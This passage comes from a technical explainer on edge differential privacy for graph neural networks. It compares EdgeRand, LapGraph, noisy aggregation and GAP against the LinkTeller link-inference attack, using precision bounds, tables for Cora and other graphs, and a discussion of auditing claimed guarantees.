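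The output has about as many links as the original, but most of them are different. The table gives the expected results on Cora, calculated from the two rules. For LapGraph, the calculation assumes a correct link count that uses none of the privacy budget.

| ε | EdgeRand: real links kept | EdgeRand: false links added | LapGraph: real links kept | LapGraph: false links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
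| 1 | 3,970 | 984,000 | 22 | 5,410 |
| 3 | 5,170 | 174,000 | 157 | 5,270 |
| 5 | 5,390 | 24,500 | 980 | 4,450 |
| 7 | 5,420 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 2,130 |
| 10 | 5,430 | 170 | 4,950 | 475 |

At ε = 1, LapGraph solves the memory problem but not the accuracy one, because it gives the model only 22 of Cora's 5,429 real links. Up to ε = 5, the share of the model's links that are real is the same for both methods, rising from 0.4% at ε = 1 to 18% at ε = 5.

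### A limit on precision

That share is no coincidence. It is the highest precision that edge differential privacy allows. To see why, take the earlier formula for precision in a graph where a share $\rho$ of all pairs is linked. Recall is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false positive rate. Put that maximum into the formula, and the false positive rate cancels:

$$\text{precision}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}\rho}{e^{\varepsilon}\rho+1-\rho}\le e^{\varepsilon}\rho.$$

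The last step holds because the denominator is never below 1. Wu, Long and colleagues prove the simpler bound, $e^\varepsilon\rho$, where $\rho$ is the density among the nodes the attacker is interested in. In a graph with 1% density, ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) limits the attacker's precision to at most 2%, twice that of random guessing.

The simpler limit soon stops being useful. The table compares it with the tighter form at two densities.

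| ε | 1% density, simple limit | 1% density, tighter limit | One pair in 500, simple limit | One pair in 500, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | above 100% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| 7 | above 100% | 92% | above 100% | 69% |

Sparse graphs have a lower limit on attack precision at the same ε, but they also need a larger ε before the perturbed graph contains enough real links to be useful. On Cora, real links outnumber the false ones EdgeRand adds only when ε is above about 6.5, and at that point the limit is already 50%.

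Real networks also break an assumption of the proof. Wu, Long and colleagues assume that Alice, who owns the links, picks her graph uniformly at random from all possible graphs. Under that assumption, neither users' attributes nor their other links help predict whether two users are connected, but in friendship networks both do. On citation networks, comparing attributes alone separates linked from unlinked pairs fairly well, so an attacker's precision can exceed the graph's density even when ε is 0.

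The guarantee limits how much the private output adds to what the attacker already knows. The output can multiply the attacker's odds on a link by at most $e^\varepsilon$, provided the other links do not depend on that one. For example, if the attacker already gives Ana and Ben a 20% chance of being friends because they live in the same village and like the same obscure band, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ the output can raise this to at most about 40%. The limit is weaker when links come in groups. If five people are either all friends or all strangers, the two cases differ by ten links, so the output can change the odds by a factor of up to $e^{10\varepsilon}$.

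### The tests against LinkTeller

Wu, Long and colleagues ran LinkTeller against GCNs that used each kind of perturbed graph, at every whole-number ε from 1 to 10, on the Twitch, PPI and Flickr graphs. They compared the private models with an unprotected GCN and with a plain neural network that uses only node attributes. The plain network protects links perfectly because it doesn't use them, so a private GNN is worth using only if it is more accurate.

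The attack's F1 score was almost 0 when ε was small. When ε was large, it was close to the score against the unprotected model, and the paper concludes that neither method always protects the links when ε is above 5. The Cora calculation helps explain this, since the share of links in the perturbed graph that are real rises from 18% at ε = 5 to about 60% at ε = 7.

Accuracy mostly rose with ε. On most graphs, the unprotected GCN was only slightly more accurate than the plain network, and almost every private model that stopped the attack lost a great deal of accuracy. On PPI, the plain network beat even the unprotected GCN, so the owner would do best to leave the links out. The English-language Twitch graph was an exception to the trend, with slightly better results when there was more noise. Wu, Long and colleagues suggest that some random links helped because this graph is much sparser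 than the Spanish one used for training.

Their best example of a compromise is the Russian Twitch graph at ε = 7, where the private model was more accurate than the plain network and the attack had fairly low success against users with few friends. But a guarantee with ε = 7 is very weak, so the evidence for this protection is experimental and specific to LinkTeller, much like the evidence for defences without guarantees.

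EdgeRand and LapGraph gave about equally accurate models at small ε. At large ε, EdgeRand usually gave more accurate models and LapGraph resisted the attack better. This is probably because, as in the Cora table, EdgeRand keeps nearly all the real links once ε reaches 5, while LapGraph still discards many.

Users with many friends were less protected, although LinkTeller's success against unprotected models had depended little on how many friends people had. Both methods add noise to every pair independently, so everyone gets about the same number of false links. With EdgeRand at ε = 7, a paper in the Cora dataset gets 2.5 false links on average. These make up more than half of the links of a paper with two real ones, but only about one in 20 for a paper with 50. People with few friends got this extra protection without losing any more accuracy than others.

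### Adding noise inside message passing

Noisy aggregation keeps the real graph and hides each link in the sum that a node computes over its neighbours. Wu, Fang and colleagues write one layer as

$$H_v^{(l)} = \text{Act}\left(\text{AGG}\left(\frac{W_l H_u^{(l-1)}}{\|H_u^{(l-1)}\|_2},\ u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\right)+z\right),\qquad z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I_d).$$

The layer scales each neighbour's representation to length 1, multiplies it by the weights $W_l$, and combines the results using the model's usual rule, AGG. It then adds random noise $z$ with standard deviation σ to each of the $d$ numbers in the result and applies a function Act. The scaling limits the length of each neighbour's contribution to $\|W_l\|_{op}$, the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which $W_l$ can lengthen a vector. Without this limit, one neighbour with large enough attributes could outweigh any amount of noise.

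Their theorem gives a lower limit on the errors of any attacker, for any pair of nodes in any graph:

$$\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-C\,\frac{\sum_{l}\|W_l\|_{op}^2}{\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

The false negative rate is 1 minus recall. The constant $C$ is 1 for the GCN, for GraphSAGE with averaging and for a model that takes plain sums. It is 4 for graph attention networks and for GraphSAGE with max pooling, which keeps the largest value from any neighbour. An attacker who guesses at random has error rates that add up to 1, so a limit of 1 means perfect protection and a limit of 0 means none.

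The proof bounds the distance between the model's outputs with and without the link. Each layer adds at most $C\|W_l\|_{op}^2/\sigma^2$ to that distance, and a standard inequality turns the total into a limit on how well any test can tell the two cases apart. Every layer uses the links again, so deeper models leak more. The limits below assume weights with operator norm 1 and $C=1$.

| Noise σ | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
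|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | nearly 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Doubling all the weights cancels the effect of doubling the noise, as does switching from a GCN to an attention network with the same weights.

The theorem holds even if the attacker sees the weights and every layer's representations, so publishing all the layers reveals no more, in the worst case, than publishing only the last. But it sets a minimum on the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which is the wrong quantity for a sparse graph. A minimum of 0.07 would allow an attacker to find 93% of the links with no false positives. Gaussian noise also gives an ordinary guarantee in terms of ε and δ, which does restrict attackers at low false positive rates, so the weakness is in how the theorem states the result.

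The theorem also covers only one pass through the model, but LinkTeller needs a new pass for every user whose attributes it alters. If the owner draws fresh noise each time, the exponent grows with the number of passes, and a limit of 0.07 would shrink to almost zero after the 501 queries needed for 500 users. Graphs perturbed by EdgeRand or LapGraph don't have this problem.

### Why a failed attack proves little

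Wu, Fang and colleagues trained two-layer noisy models on Cora and attacked their embeddings using cosine similarity. In one set of runs, they fixed σ at 1, 2 or 4 and let training choose the weights freely. With embeddings of more than 1,024 dimensions, the attack's AUC fell below 0.6 while the model's accuracy stayed above 0.7, so these models were both private and useful when judged by this attack.

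However, the theorem guaranteed practically no error for the attacker, because the operator norms of the weights grew rapidly as the noise and the length of the embeddings increased. Training had made the signal larger to overcome the noise. Noise of 4 with weights of norm 400 protects a link no better than noise of 0.01 with weights of norm 1.

The attack may have failed because of how cosine similarity handles long embeddings. Noise of size σ in each of $d$ numbers has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so it is 16 times longer with 8,192 numbers than with 32, and all of it affects cosine similarity. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on $d$. Longer embeddings wouldn't stop an attacker who can work out in which direction a link would push the output, because that attacker can ignore the noise in every other direction, but nobody tried such an attack on these models.

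In other runs, the experimenters held the operator norms near 1 and used σ from 0.01 to 1. More protection now meant less accuracy, as expected. At σ = 0.01 and 0.05 the attack had some success against short embeddings, and longer embeddings reduced both its success and the model's accuracy. But with two layers and σ = 0.05, the exponent in the theorem is 800, so there is no meaningful guarantee there either. Of the noise levels tested in these runs, only σ = 1 gave a limit clearly above zero.

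They tested models of different depths with σ = 0.05 and 128-dimensional embeddings. One layer usually gave the best balance, and models with more than five layers tended to lose accuracy.

They also found that noisy aggregation gave better accuracy than randomly flipping links, the idea behind EdgeRand, for the same attack success. They measured attack success with the cosine attack, which favours a defence that happens to defeat this attack over one with a mathematical guarantee.

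Attacks are still useful for auditing, because a successful one can disprove a claimed guarantee. If an owner claims ε = 1 and an attack reaches 20% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, the ratio of the two rates is 200, so the true ε is at least ln 200, or 5.3. This bound is valid only if the auditor compares runs of the system with and without the same link, and does so enough times to measure a rate of 0.1%. Most attack papers instead compare linked pairs with randomly chosen unlinked ones, which could produce a ratio of 200 through homophily alone. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, the 2026 work on published graphs, uses attacks for auditing.

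### Computing the noisy sums once

GAP, the method of Sajadmanesh and colleagues, also adds Gaussian noise to the sums over neighbours, but it reads the graph only a few times in total. It has three parts:

1. An encoder learns short embeddings from the attributes and labels, without any links.
2. An aggregation step adds up the neighbours' embeddings, adds noise, and repeats this for as many hops as the designer wants.
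3. A classifier trains on the stored noisy sums.

Only the aggregation step uses the links. The classifier can train for any number of steps, and the model can answer any number of queries, without increasing the total ε, because both reuse the stored sums. If the noise were added inside an ordinary GNN instead, every training update would read the graph again and increase the total ε.

Stored sums only cover users' attributes as they were when the owner computed the sums. If a customer such as Bob submitted new or altered attributes, the owner would have to compute new sums, and each new computation on the same links would use more of the budget.

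The paper's formulas for Gaussian noise give the amount required. If every embedding has length 1, one link changes one node's sum by at most 1. With two hops and a δ of one in a million, ε = 1 then requires σ of about 7.6, and ε = 5 requires about 1.6. For a user with three friends, the sum has a length of at most 3, too small to stand out from the noise, but for a user with 500 similar friends it can reach 500.

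This probably helps to explain where GAP works well. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested it on three medium to large graphs, Facebook, Reddit and Amazon. They report that it beat competing methods on Reddit from ε = 0.1 upwards, and that it always did at least as well as a plain network trained privately without links. In the version of Reddit that Wu, Fang and colleagues used, 233,000 posts have 115 million links, hundreds for each post. Accuracy at ε = 0.1 on a graph like that is impressive, but it doesn't show that the same is possible on a graph like Cora, which has four links per node.

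### One friendship or a whole friend list

Edge differential privacy limits what a model's outputs reveal about any single link, but the guarantee is weaker for many links together. Removing all the links of someone with 20 friends can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{20\varepsilon}$, which is about 485 million at ε = 1. An attacker might therefore be unable to tell whether Ana knows Ben, yet be quite sure that she has many friends and which group they belong to. To guarantee ε = 1 for the whole list of 20 friends, the owner would need ε = 0.05 per link.

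Values of ε from different papers may also refer to different things. Wu, Long and colleagues count a friendship as one link. Sajadmanesh and colleagues use directed links, so a mutual friendship counts as two, and its protection can be as weak as 2ε.

Node-level differential privacy hides a person's presence, including their attributes and all their links. GAP can provide it if the owner also trains the other parts of the model privately. On Reddit, GAP beat the competing methods from ε = 1 upwards with this guarantee, and from ε = 0.1 when protecting only single links. According to Sajadmanesh and colleagues, one earlier method with node-level guarantees needs a public graph to train on, and another handles only one layer and doesn't protect the links when the model answers queries.

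Both guarantees weaken over time, because a platform has to update its perturbed graph or stored sums as users make new friends. A friendship that lasts through ten updates at ε = 1 can end up with a total ε of 10.
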